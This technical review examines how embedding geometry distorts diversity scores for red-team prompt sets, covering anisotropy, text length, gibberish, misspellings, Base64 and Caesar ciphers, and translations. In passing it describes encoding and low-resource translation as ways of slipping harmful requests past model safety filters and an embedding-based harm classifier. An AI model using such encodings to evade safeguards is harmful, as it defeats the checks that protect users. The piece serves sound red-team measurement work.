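A high floor means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone around a shared direction instead of spreading evenly around the origin. Researchers call this anisotropy but measure it in different ways. Chen and colleagues call an encoder anisotropic if its average similarity is well above zero, and all 40 of their models meet that definition.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, uses a different measure, the share of total variance in the most variable dimension. Nine of 19 encoders exceeded the 1% threshold. Nearly all the contrastively trained encoders were among the ten that did not, which spread their variance more evenly across dimensions, though E5-Mistral was an exception.

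The two measures can give conflicting results for the same encoder. E5-large is well spread by Parupudi's measure, although its average similarity in Chen and colleagues' test was 0.73. This is possible because variance describes how vectors differ from their average, so vectors inside a narrow cone can still vary evenly around its centre.

Parupudi compared cosine similarity with 18 other ways of comparing vectors, on seven sets of sentence pairs. With well-spread encoders, the best alternative improved the rank correlation by only 0.001 on average. With the other nine encoders it improved it by 0.055, but removing the dominant directions eliminated most of that gain. A tester with a well-spread encoder therefore gains almost nothing from a new similarity formula, but still has to allow for the floor. The sentence pairs were ordinary text, so these results don't show how the geometry looks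 for gibberish.

### Longer texts and higher similarity

Prompt length can change a diversity score even when the topics stay the same. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With bge-base-en-v1.5, the average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With DeBERTa-v3-base, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

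With the BGE encoder, the same topics would have a mean pairwise distance of 0.55 as short prompts and 0.39 as long ones. A set of one-line questions could therefore score as more varied than a set of long role-play prompts that used many more strategies.

The encoder developer Jina AI found the same tendency in its jina-embeddings-v3, using 1,460 documents from a standard search collection. The average similarity was 0.254 between single sentences, 0.343 between whole documents (119 words on average) and 0.658 between blocks of ten documents joined together. Jina AI attributes this to longer texts containing more ideas, so that their vectors represent a wider range of meaning and are closer to other vectors. It adds that repeating one document several times wouldn't have this effect, but reports no test of that.

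Mean pooling probably contributes to the length effect, but it can't fully explain it. According to Tacheny, bge-base-en-v1.5 uses the vector of the start marker instead of averaging its token vectors. If Liu and Shu ran it that way, they found a large length effect without any averaging at the end. The effect also varies in sign and size. On Stack Exchange answers, similarity with BGE barely changed with length, while similarity with all-mpnet-base-v2 fell as texts grew to about 40 words.

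All these tests used readable English. For unreadable text, the number of tokens may matter more than the number of words, because a tokenizer can split a short string into many tokens. This is an inference from how tokenizers work, and no measurement here confirms it.

### Experiments with random strings and typing errors

The gte-large example compares one random string with one sentence, but a diversity score for a set of gibberish prompts also depends on how similar the strings are to each other. Two strings can both be far from English and still be close together if their embeddings mainly reflect that they look like noise.

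Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022), in *Signal in Noise*, provide the most detailed evidence that a language model can group text in this way. They used CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from its characters and so needs neither fragments nor an unknown token. They gave it 40,000 common English words, 40,000 random strings of matching lengths and 20,000 pseudowords (invented words that look pronounceable, such as "flought"). They then reduced the vectors to a map and drew the axis along which the words and random strings differed most.

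On a scale from 0 to 1, the median position was 0.75 for real words, 0.50 for pseudowords and 0.17 for random strings. The spread within each group was 0.11 to 0.15. The groups fell in the same order under a second mapping method, but closer together. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the full vectors of half the real words and random strings. They report 98.9% accuracy on held-out items, though the errors they list suggest a figure nearer 98%. The classifier labeled 12,894 of the pseudowords as real words and 7,106 as random strings.

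The random strings also had less internal structure on the map than the real words. They varied mainly by length and by a few features of spelling, such as a final "s". If a sentence encoder arranged text the same way, gibberish prompts would lie far from the English prompts but fairly close to each other. The first gibberish prompt added to an English set would then raise the diversity score a lot, and the fiftieth would raise it much less.

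Random strings may cluster in sentence encoders too, but this is an inference. CharacterBERT is not a sentence encoder, the study that used it embedded only single words, and distances on a flattened map don't convert into cosine similarities. Two studies measured sentence encoders directly, but neither measured similarities within a large set of random strings. Chen and colleagues measured single tokens, which include fragments but not whole random strings. *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) compared chatbot reference answers with random words and found a similarity of about 0.5 with the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older model, and about 0 with a Sentence Transformers model.

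In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested lighter damage on current encoders. They made three noisy copies each of academic papers, news articles and legislation: one with a random quarter of the characters capitalised, one with every tenth character deleted, and one with letters replaced by digits, such as "e" with "3". They also shuffled the words or sentences, which they counted as changing the meaning. By their standard, a good encoder should make the original most similar to its noisy copies, less similar to a summary and least similar to a shuffled version.

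All five commercial encoders did badly. The best, Google's gemini-embedding-001, scored 0.319 out of 1. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.243, Voyage AI's voyage-3-large 0.229 and Cohere's embed-v4.0 0.070. OpenAI's smaller text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011, even though it did best of the five on a separate clustering test. Levenshtein ratio, an old measure based on the number of single-character edits between two texts, scored slightly higher than all five, at 0.333.

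These scores reflect sensitivity to word order as well as to noise. An encoder that ignores word order gives a shuffled text nearly the same vector as the original and loses points for it, however well it handles typing errors. The paper also defines the score in two ways. In the main text, a document counts only if all three comparisons hold, but in the appendix, the score is the average of the three comparisons' success rates.

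If the appendix is right, text-embedding-3-small's average of 0.011 means that no single comparison succeeded more than about 3% of the time. So for at least 97% of the documents, the encoder placed at least one noisy copy further from the original than a summary that left out most of the content. The same reasoning gives at least 79% for embed-v4.0. The averages for the other three encoders are too high to give a useful bound.

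This matters for the "misspelling" attack style in RainbowPlus. An encoder that moves a text this far for missing letters or swapped digits could score twenty misspellings of one request as a fairly varied set, even though all of them are still readable. The size of the effect would depend on the encoder and the kind of error. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lowercases text before tokenizing it, so random capitals would not change its vectors.

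## Ciphers and encodings in a set of prompts

A code changes nearly every character of a prompt, whereas misspellings leave most words recognisable, but anyone who knows the code's rule can recover the original exactly. Testers use encoded prompts because a language model can sometimes follow a disguised request that its safety filters fail to interpret, as *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) explains. Under the working standard above, the same request written in ten codes counts as one attack, provided the target model can decode them.

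### How the two main kinds of code work

*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) distinguishes substitution ciphers, such as the Caesar cipher, from character encodings, such as Base64.

A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. The Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and ROT13 moves each one thirteen places. With a shift of three, "How do I bake bread?" becomes "Krz gr L ednh euhdg?" There are 25 possible shifts, so one question has 25 Caesar versions. All of them keep the spaces, punctuation and word lengths, and within one version "bread" always turns into the same five letters.

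Base64 works on the numbers in which a computer stores text. For "cat" these are 99, 97 and 116, which make 24 binary digits in three groups of eight. Base64 cuts the same digits into four groups of six:

011000 110110 000101 110100

Base64 converts the text "cat" into the numbers 24, 54, 5 and 52. Each number gives the position of a character in a list of 64, counting from zero. The list contains the capital letters, the small letters, the digits, "+" and "/", in that order, so the result is Y2F0. If the text doesn't fill its last group of three characters, the software pads the bits with zeros and adds one or two equals signs to the end of the result.

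A space in front of the word pushes every letter one place along, so the cuts fall at different points in each letter:

| Text | Base64 |
|---|---|
| "cat" | Y2F0 |
| one space, then "cat" | IGNhdA== |
| two spaces, then "cat" | ICBjYXQ= |
| three spaces, then "cat" | ICAgY2F0 |

With three spaces before "cat", the letters line up again and Y2F0 reappears in the Base64 text. Replacing a letter changes very little because the other letters stay in place, so "bat" is YmF0. In a longer text, a single space at the start can change every character of the encoding. "How do I bake bread?" is SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8= without a leading space and IEhvdyBkbyBJIGJha2UgYnJlYWQ/ with one. Both strings have 28 characters, and they differ at every position.

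The choice of cipher or encoding affects even diversity scores that don't use an embedding model. If a tester applies ROT13 to a whole set of prompts, a word-overlap score such as Self-BLEU stays the same, because prompts that shared a word now share its coded form. Base64 usually turns each prompt into one unbroken string, so different prompts have no words in common and the set's measured diversity is close to the maximum.

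With encoders that use WordPiece, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, long Base64 prompts can have the opposite effect. Base64 turns every three characters into four and leaves no spaces, so a prompt of more than 75 characters becomes an unbroken run of more than 100, which common WordPiece software replaces with the unknown token. The tokenizer splits off only the zero, one or two equals signs at the end, so a set of long Base64 prompts would produce hardly more than three different inputs, whatever the prompts ask. A slash would also break the run, but English text seldom produces one. Some Base64 software starts a new line after every 76 characters, which keeps each run short enough for the tokenizer to break it into fragments instead of replacing it. A formatting option that few testers would think to report could therefore determine whether such a set scores near zero.

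### Measurements of coded text

No published figure appears to exist for the cosine similarity between a plain sentence and its Base64 or Caesar cipher version, or between two encodings of the same sentence. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024) describes the ideal that variants of one sentence get vectors close together, but it covers non-standard spelling, not ciphers.

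The closest measurement comes from medicine. In *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models*, Sheth, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that encrypts the sensitive words in a clinical text before an outside language model receives it. To check that the ciphertext doesn't reveal the words, they ran each word and its ciphertext through an unnamed off-the-shelf sentence encoder. They then compared the similarity of these true pairs with that of shuffled pairs, which matched each word with another word's ciphertext.

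Sheth and colleagues tried nine methods, including standard encryption and several kinds of hash (a scrambling that nobody can reverse). With every method, the encoder placed encrypted words no closer to their originals than to other words. A word and its own encrypted form were more similar than a mismatched pair only about half the time (AUC between 0.49 and 0.51), and the largest difference in average similarity was 0.003. Sheth and colleagues report these differences but not the similarities themselves, so the result doesn't show whether plain and encrypted words were far apart or fairly close.

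A second test used 100 common medical words in short, neutral contexts, once in plain form and once encrypted, to check whether words that were close together in plain form were also close when encrypted. They were not, with rank correlations between the two sets of similarities of −0.01, −0.15 and 0.02 for the three ciphers tested. If coded prompts behave the same way, the distances among them contain no information about how varied the requests are.

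Sheth and colleagues' results may not carry over to prompts in ROT13 or Base64. They used ciphers with a secret key, designed to remove every trace of the original, so an encoder that matched words to their ciphertexts would in effect have broken the encryption. ROT13 and Base64 have no key, and an encoder could learn something about them if its training data contained enough examples. Even without such training, ROT13 preserves word lengths and repeated words. The tests also covered single words rather than whole prompts.

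In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on prompts encoded entirely in Base64. They trained classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using only the vectors from bge-small-en-v1.5, a small English encoder. Their best classifier flagged 7 of 100 harmful prompts in Base64. When software decoded the prompts first, the classifier flagged all 100, and its average estimated probability of harm rose from 0.09 to 0.63. Encoding therefore moved most of the vectors out of the region the classifier had learned to associate with harm, but the experiment doesn't show how far they moved or whether they ended up near each other.

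Ahmed and colleagues say that encoded prompts appear similar to harmless ones in the embedding space. Their result doesn't establish this, because the classifier had only two labels and had to assign "harmless" to anything it didn't recognise. Their figures for harmless prompts also conflict. They report that none of the 2,000 harmless prompts in the test set scored above 0.027, but the classifier's precision of 95.2% implies that more than a hundred passed the threshold of 0.25.

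Zychlinski and Kainan studied tokenizers rather than encoders. They rewrote about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including Base64, a Caesar shift of three and reversed text, and measured the average number of characters per token with four language models' tokenizers. A single cut-off for each tokenizer, between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, separated plain from coded prompts with at least 99% accuracy. One 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after the Caesar shift. An encoder with the same token counts and a 256-token limit would process the whole plain passage but cut off the end of the coded one.

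This makes it reasonable to treat plain and coded prompts as two distinct groups. It doesn't give the similarities within or between the groups, so the calculations below use assumed values.

### Mean pairwise distance in a mixed set

Suppose that a share p of a large set of prompts is in code. Let a be the average similarity between two plain prompts, b the average between two coded ones, and c the average between a plain prompt and a coded one. If one picks two prompts at random, both are plain with probability (1 − p)², both are coded with probability p², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The mean pairwise distance is therefore

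D = 1 − [(1 − p)²a + p²b + 2p(1 − p)c]

For illustration, suppose that a = 0.6, b = 0.9 and c = 0.1. The value of a is for plain prompts on related topics. The value of b assumes that the encoder treats prompts in the same code as similar, much as the language model that Chu and colleagues studied in *Signal in Noise* treated random strings. The value of c assumes an encoder with a low similarity floor.

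The table also shows what happens if coded prompts are as far from each other as they are from plain ones, so that b is 0.1:

| Share of coded prompts | Distance if b = 0.9 | Distance if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 38% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With b = 0.9, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.59 and then falls far below 0.40. The rise comes from mixed pairs, which combine a plain prompt with a coded one. When 38% of the prompts are in code, 47% of all pairs are mixed, and each contributes a distance of 0.9. The rise requires no new topic or strategy, because the coded prompts may repeat requests already in the set. A wholly coded set has no mixed pairs, so its score depends only on b, and the set can look nearly uniform even if every prompt asks about something different.

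Setting the derivative of D to zero gives the position of the peak:

p* = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

Here p* is 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.385. The score peaks between the two extremes whenever c is smaller than both a and b, meaning that prompts resemble their own group more than the other one. The score returns to its original value at twice p*, so once more than 77% of the prompts are in code, the mixed set scores lower than the plain prompts alone.

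The first few coded prompts have the largest effect. Near p = 0, each additional percentage point raises the score by 2(a − c) / 100, which is 0.01 in this example and doesn't depend on b. If a tenth of a set is in Base64, a tester using an encoder like this one can therefore expect the score to be inflated by up to about 0.1, whether the coded prompts cluster or scatter. If most of the set is coded, whether the score is too high or too low depends on b.

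When all the similarities are high, the inflation is smaller in absolute terms but not necessarily in relative terms. For example, with a = 0.90, b = 0.95 and c = 0.78, the score rises by half, from 0.10 to a peak of 0.15.

The formula assumes a large set. For a small set, it slightly understates the mean distance because it includes pairs of a prompt with itself, counted at the group's average similarity. For example, six plain and four coded prompts form 15 plain pairs, 6 coded pairs and 24 mixed pairs. Their exact mean distance is 0.63, compared with 0.59 from the formula.

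### One request in ten codes

A set can also contain one request in many codes, unlike the mixed set above, which uses one code for many prompts. *Broken-Token* and *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* together mention at least ten ways to rewrite a text: Base64, Base32, Base58, binary digits, ASCII numbers, Morse code, a Caesar shift, Atbash (which reverses the alphabet), writing backwards, and leetspeak (which swaps letters for similar-looking digits).

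The Vendi score of such a set is easy to calculate if every pair has the same similarity s. The table K then has ones on the diagonal and s everywhere else. To find its eigenvalues, one looks for lists of numbers that K only stretches or shrinks:

- Multiplying K by a list of n ones gives 1 + (n − 1)s in every position, so this is one eigenvalue.
- Take any list whose entries add up to zero. The off-diagonal parts of each row then add up to −s times the entry on the diagonal, which leaves the list multiplied by 1 − s. There are n − 1 independent lists of this kind, so this eigenvalue occurs n − 1 times.

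Dividing by n gives one eigenvalue of (1 + (n − 1)s) / n and n − 1 eigenvalues of (1 − s) / n. (The Vendi scores in the earlier table of encoders come from the same calculation.)

For ten codings with s = 0.1, the large eigenvalue is 0.19 and the other nine are 0.09 each. The entropy is

0.19 × 1.661 + 9 × 0.09 × 2.408 = 2.266

and its exponential is 9.6. One question about bread would therefore count as 9.6 distinct prompts out of a possible ten. Mean pairwise distance would be 0.9.

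This result depends heavily on the encoder. If the codings are as similar to each other as unrelated tokens are, so that s equals the floor, they count as 8.8 prompts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 2.5 with gte-large. Neither figure shows that the ten texts mean the same thing, because ten unrelated questions whose similarity was also at the floor would get the same score.

Equal similarity is also a simplification. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* describes Base32 and Base58 as similar to Base64, so an encoder may place these three close together. If they have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and every other pair stays at 0.1, the score falls from 9.6 to 7.6. Leetspeak keeps some of the original letters and might be less similar to the rest. The score would still count types of code, although there is only one request.

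### The Vendi score of a mixed set

Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score can disagree about a set that mixes plain prompts with prompts in one code. For 100 prompts with the earlier values (a = 0.6, b = 0.9, c = 0.1), the Vendi score is 12.1 when none are in code, 13.1 when ten are, 10.3 when 38 are and 2.2 when all are. With 38 in code, mean pairwise distance is near its maximum, but the Vendi score is lower than with none.

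A theorem by Friedman and Dieng explains most of the difference. If two groups have zero similarity, the Vendi score of the whole set is the weighted geometric mean of the two groups' scores, multiplied by the exponential of the entropy of their sizes. The multiplier can't exceed 2, and for a split of 62 to 38 it is 1.94. The 62 plain prompts alone count as 9.9 distinct items and the 38 coded ones as 2.0, which gives a weighted geometric mean of 5.3 and a total of about 10. A cluster of near-identical coded prompts adds roughly one item to the count, but replacing 38 plain prompts with it removes more variety than it adds.

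The protection disappears if the embeddings of coded prompts are far apart. A hundred coded prompts with a pairwise similarity of 0.1 would have a Vendi score of about 85.

### Distance to the nearest earlier prompt

A score based on the nearest earlier prompt reacts differently, because a new prompt needs only one close match to receive a low value. Suppose 62 plain prompts and 38 coded ones arrive in some order, with b = 0.9. The first prompt has nothing to compare with. The first one from the other group gets 0.9, since everything before it is unlike it. After that, each plain prompt gets 0.4 and each coded one gets 0.1. The average is

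(61 × 0.4 + 37 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 99 = 0.29

The plain prompts alone would average 0.40, so coding part of the set lowers this score but raises mean pairwise distance. If b is 0.1 instead, every coded prompt that follows a plain one gets 0.9. With the plain prompts first, the average rises to 0.59.

Measuring distance to the nearest earlier prompt also fails for the ten codings of the bread question. With every similarity at 0.1, each coding after the first gets a distance of 0.9, as if it were a new question. In real sets the similarities vary, and since this score uses the highest one, its values would usually be lower than these averages suggest. A single earlier prompt in a similar code would be enough to lower a new prompt's score.

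## Translations in English-centred and cross-lingual encoders

Unlike coded prompts, translated prompts are in languages people ordinarily write, so an encoder's training data may include text in those languages. A translated prompt's embedding depends on how much of that text the training data includes, and on whether the developers also trained the encoder on pairs of translations. Under the working standard, one request in ten languages counts as one attack. A diversity score can count the ten versions as nearly nine distinct prompts if the encoder was trained mainly on English, but as fewer than two if it was trained on translations.

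### One question in an English-centred encoder

"Where is the hotel?" is "Hoteli iko wapi?" in Swahili, "Ble mae'r gwesty?" in Welsh and "ሆቴሉ የት ነው?" in Amharic. Swahili and Amharic both borrowed the word "hotel", but only the Swahili spelling helps an encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Its tokenizer splits "hoteli" into "hotel" and "i", and the first token appeared in many English sentences about hotels in the encoder's training data. The Swahili question is probably embedded closer to the English one than the Welsh question is, because the tokenizer breaks "gwesty" into fragments with no such association with hotels.

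The vocabulary lacks the Amharic letters, so each word becomes the unknown token, as the emojis did, and the borrowing disappears. "ባቡሩ የት ነው?" ("Where is the train?") therefore gets exactly the same vector.

*Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) describes both outcomes for BERT, the English language model that many sentence encoders build on. Its statement that words in non-Latin alphabets become unknown tokens is a little too broad. BERT's English vocabulary includes the Greek and Cyrillic letters as single tokens, so a Russian word usually breaks into letters and keeps its spelling, although the encoder learned very little about what those letters mean together.

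Shared spelling can also mislead. The Indonesian word for water is "air", and an English-centred encoder will treat it as the English word.

If the similarities between ten translations all sit at all-MiniLM-L6-v2's floor of 0.2, the translations score the same as the ten codings did, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.80 and a Vendi score of 8.8. If four of the ten are in scripts missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary and have the same number of words, they share one vector, and the distance falls to 0.69 and the Vendi score to 5.3. The lower scores are closer to the truth, since the set contains one request in ten languages, but only by accident. Four different requests in those scripts would also share one vector if they had the same number of words.

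A larger vocabulary doesn't solve the problem by itself. XLM-R, a language model trained on text in 100 languages, has about 250,000 vocabulary entries drawn from all of them. Reimers and Gurevych turned it into a sentence encoder using only English sentence pairs, then compared its similarity scores with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.83 for pairs of Spanish sentences and 0.64 for pairs of Arabic ones, but only 0.55 for English-Spanish pairs and 0.44 for English-Arabic pairs. An encoder like this can give a usable diversity score for a set of Arabic prompts but a poor one for a set that is half Arabic, half English.

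### Training on translation pairs

Developers of cross-lingual encoders use parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. One method is translation ranking. The encoder receives an English sentence s, its true translation t and a number of wrong translations, and training raises the share

p = exp(cos(s, t)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(s, tⱼ)/τ)

where the sum runs over the true translation and all the wrong ones. This is the contrastive training described earlier, with the translation in the role of the related text. For "How do I bake bread?", the encoder has to put "Sut mae pobi bara?" above, say, a Welsh question about trains. A question about trains is an easy alternative to reject. A Welsh question about baking cakes teaches more, because its vector is already close.

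Google's multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder (mUSE) covers 16 languages and partly relies on this method. As Reimers and Gurevych explain, its developers first trained it with random wrong translations, used the resulting model to find wrong translations that scored high, and trained it again on those. LaBSE, also from Google, was trained on six billion translation pairs in 109 languages. LASER, an older Facebook encoder covering 93 languages, has a different design. One half of the model turns a sentence into a vector and the other half generates the translation from that vector, so sentences with the same translation tend to get similar vectors.

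Reimers and Gurevych introduced a second method, multilingual distillation. They start with an English encoder that already works well, the teacher, and train a new model, the student, to reproduce its vectors. Write T for the teacher and S for the student. For each English sentence s with translation t, the loss is

L = ‖T(s) − S(s)‖² + ‖T(s) − S(t)‖²

The student has to give both the English sentence and its translation the teacher's vector for the English sentence. Suppose the teacher encodes the bread question as (0.6, 0.8). If the student matches that vector for the English but encodes the Welsh as (0.8, 0.6), the first term is 0, the second is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the cosine similarity between the two student vectors is 0.96. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos), so a squared distance of 0.2 corresponds to a similarity of 0.9.

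Distillation therefore trains a translation's embedding towards a particular point, whereas ranking only requires the translation to be more similar to the source than the alternatives are. With τ at 0.1, a true translation at similarity 0.7 gets about 400 times the weight of a wrong one at 0.1, so further training does little to move it closer. Two encoders can both rank the right translation first every time and still give the same pair quite different similarities.

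Distillation can work with fairly little data. With 1,000 English–German pairs from subtitled talks, the student's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.72, and with 25,000 it was 0.80, about as good as with the full collection. Arabic needed more data, with the correlation rising from 0.48 at 1,000 pairs to 0.70 at 25,000 and 0.78 at about 774,000. The student also inherits the teacher's strengths and weaknesses, so if the English teacher gives two attack strategies nearly the same vector, the student will tend to do so in every language it was trained on.

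Recent encoders combine these methods. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) first trained an encoder for 200 languages with a loss for generating translations and a ranking loss. They then used it to teach a student encoder that covers about 4,200 language varieties.

### Ten translations that count as one prompt

By the equal-similarity formula, ten translations with a pairwise similarity of 0.9 have a Vendi score of about 1.65 and a mean pairwise distance of 0.10. Adding ten more languages at the same similarity would raise the Vendi score only to 1.81 and leave the mean distance unchanged.

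This is nearly right as a count of attacks, since the translations count as one attack under the working standard. But a low score doesn't show that the set tests only one thing. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 complied far more often in Zulu than in English, yet a good cross-lingual encoder would give each English request and its Zulu version almost the same vector. The score would also be the same whether the target model refused all ten translations or answered nine of them. A tester who deletes near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.9 could remove the Zulu prompts and keep the English ones.

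Cross-lingual encoders also differ in how they score prompts that are similar but not translations of each other. In tests by Reimers and Gurevych, LaBSE and LASER were best at finding exact translations in large collections (93.5 and 93.0 out of 100, against 88.6 for the best distilled model and 87.7 for mUSE). But the distilled model and mUSE did better on graded similarity between sentences in different languages, with average rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.81, against 0.74 for LaBSE and 0.67 for LASER.

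One of their examples pairs a German sentence giving the dates and host city of the 2014 Youth Olympics with an English one saying only that China hosted them. An encoder built to find exact translations should separate these. But a red-team prompt reworded with one detail missing is usually the same attack, so separating the two versions would make a set of prompts look more varied than it is. A tester who picks an encoder by its translation-matching score may therefore choose one that exaggerates the variety of rewordings.

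### Vectors that carry language as well as meaning

Many encoders fall between the English-centred encoder and the ideal cross-lingual one. Their vectors reflect meaning, but two sentences are also closer together if they are in the same language. Reimers and Gurevych, following earlier work, call this language bias.

*LAWDR* (Gong, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2021) models each sentence vector as the sum of a language component and a meaning component at right angles to each other, so the similarity of two sentences is the sum of a part from language and a part from meaning. To apply this to diversity scores, we can assume that the language component makes up a share w of each vector's squared length, and that the components of different languages are also at right angles. The same request in two languages then has a similarity of 1 − w, and two unrelated requests in one language have a similarity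 of w.

| Share of language, w | Vendi score of one request in ten languages | Vendi score of ten unrelated requests in one language |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 7.7 | 3.2 |

At w = 0.5, one request in ten languages gets the same score as ten requests in one language. When w is higher, translating an old prompt raises the score more than writing a new one.

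In 2020, Reimers and Gurevych tested four encoders for the bias. They used ten sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, each for one language combination, such as English–Arabic or Spanish–Spanish. Within a set, a language component shifts every pair's similarity score by roughly the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. When all ten sets are pooled, same-language pairs rank higher regardless of meaning, and the correlation with human ratings should drop.

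| Encoder | Average over separate sets | All pairs pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 69.5 | 68.6 | −0.92 |
| LaBSE | 74.4 | 73.1 | −1.29 |
| mUSE | 81.7 | 81.6 | −0.19 |
| Distilled XLM-R | 84.0 | 83.9 | −0.11 |

(The values are rank correlations multiplied by 100, and the differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) The drops for LASER and LaBSE were statistically significant, and the other two were not. A plot of English sentences and their Russian translations showed LaBSE's vectors in two clearly separate groups. A drop of about one point is small, but it measures how much the ranking worsened, not w. A diversity score uses the similarities themselves, so it could shift by more. All the languages in the test had plenty of training data, so the test doesn't show how strong the bias is for Zulu or Hmong.

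Gong and colleagues measured the language component directly in three pre-trained language models of that period. They took about 2,650 English and French sentences from matching documents, averaged each sentence's token vectors, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two languages apart. They estimated the language component by finding the directions that dominate one language's sentence vectors, then subtracted those directions.

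| Model | Accuracy with full vectors | With the language component only | After removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.3% | 100.0% | 52.5% |
| XLM | 97.3% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| XLM-R | 94.7% | 97.6% | 52.0% |

Guessing gives about 50%, so a linear classifier performed close to chance once the component was removed. Removing it also made it much easier to find the French version of an English document among more than half a million. With averaged sentence vectors and cosine similarity, the share of correct matches rose from 8.1% to 85.1% for BERT and from 4.7% to 60.7% for XLM-R. None of these models had undergone alignment training for sentence similarity, so the figures show how much language can dominate raw vectors, but they are not estimates for LaBSE or its successors.

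The same thing happens in vectors from large language models. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took sentence vectors from LLaMA-2-7B without further training. In 18 languages, they compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. The average cosine distance was 0.203 between translations and 0.237 between unrelated sentences in the same language. If every pair in a set of ten were exactly the average distance apart, ten translations of one sentence would have a Vendi score of 2.4, barely below the 2.7 for ten unrelated sentences.

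Lin and colleagues then estimated the language directions from 1,500 sentences in 15 languages. They subtracted the average of each group of translations from its members, which left mostly differences in language, and removed the 14 strongest directions from the model's later layers. The distance between translations grew to 0.254, but the distance between unrelated sentences grew much more, to 0.499. The same calculation gives Vendi scores of 2.8 for the translations and 5.3 for the unrelated sentences. A tester who looked only at the translations would think the correction had made the score worse.

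Language components are probably not at right angles for every pair of languages, although the simple model assumes they are. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) found in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* that representations in a 103-language translation model cluster by language family and, in the lowest layers, by script. Serbian, written in Cyrillic, and Croatian, written in Latin letters, were each other's nearest neighbours at every stage examined and nearly coincided at the top of the encoder.

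If sentence encoders behave alike, ten translations into Slavic languages would score as less varied than ten into languages from unrelated families, regardless of how the target model responds to them. This is only suggestive, because the similarity measure used ignores shifts and rescalings of the vectors, so two languages can be nearly identical by that measure and still be far apart in cosine similarity.

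### How well current encoders align low-resource languages

The usual test of alignment is translation matching. The encoder gets a sentence in one language and a pool of sentences in another, and it passes if the true translation has the highest cosine similarity. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), a benchmark for African languages, runs this test on news-style sentences, Bible verses and film reviews.

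Janeiro and colleagues compared their encoder, OmniSONAR, with older and current ones by the share of sentences each incorrectly matched with English sentences. They used the Bible and FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations. They did not report the middle column below, which is calculated from their averages for the 80 languages that all the older encoders in the comparison cover and for the full set of 201.

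| Encoder | 80 shared languages | Other 121 languages | 1,560 languages, Bible |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.3% | about 12% | 72.4% |
| LaBSE | 1.1% | about 16% | 80.3% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 9.0% | about 34% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.3% | about 36% | 85.4% |
| SONAR | 0.2% | about 2% | 68.7% |
| OmniSONAR | 0.1% | about 1% | 3.9% |

EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding, general-purpose encoders from 2025, do well on standard similarity tests, but on this test they are far behind LaBSE, which is five years older. A tester who switches to a recent encoder because it ranks high on a general leaderboard may therefore get worse alignment in low-resource languages. Even OmniSONAR had an error rate of 22.3% on the 38 languages compared in AfroMT, a translation collection, and 16.4% on BOUQuET, which has more varied kinds of text. Red-team prompts are often informal or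 oddly phrased, so encoders may make more errors on them than on news and scripture.

Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, tested four encoders on 6,654 language directions. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the true translation ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks second, and 1/n when it ranks nth. Microsoft's Harrier averaged 0.963, multilingual-e5-large 0.953, GTE 0.903 and jina-embeddings-v3 0.828. Although jina-embeddings-v3 had the lowest average, it was the best of the four in 1,540 directions, nearly a quarter of the total, so its quality must vary widely between languages. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that users should choose an encoder and set a similarity threshold separately for each direction, since typical similarities may also differ between directions. A single cut-off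 for "near-duplicate" across a multilingual prompt set would ignore these possible differences.

The per-language accuracies that Reimers and Gurevych published for the encoders of 2020 show how widely accuracy can vary between languages, which an average hides. The test measures how accurately an encoder matches up to 1,000 sentences from Tatoeba, a database of example sentences for language learners, with their English translations.

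| Language | LASER | mUSE | LaBSE | Distilled XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | 95.5% | 82.2% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| Greek | 95.0% | 1.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
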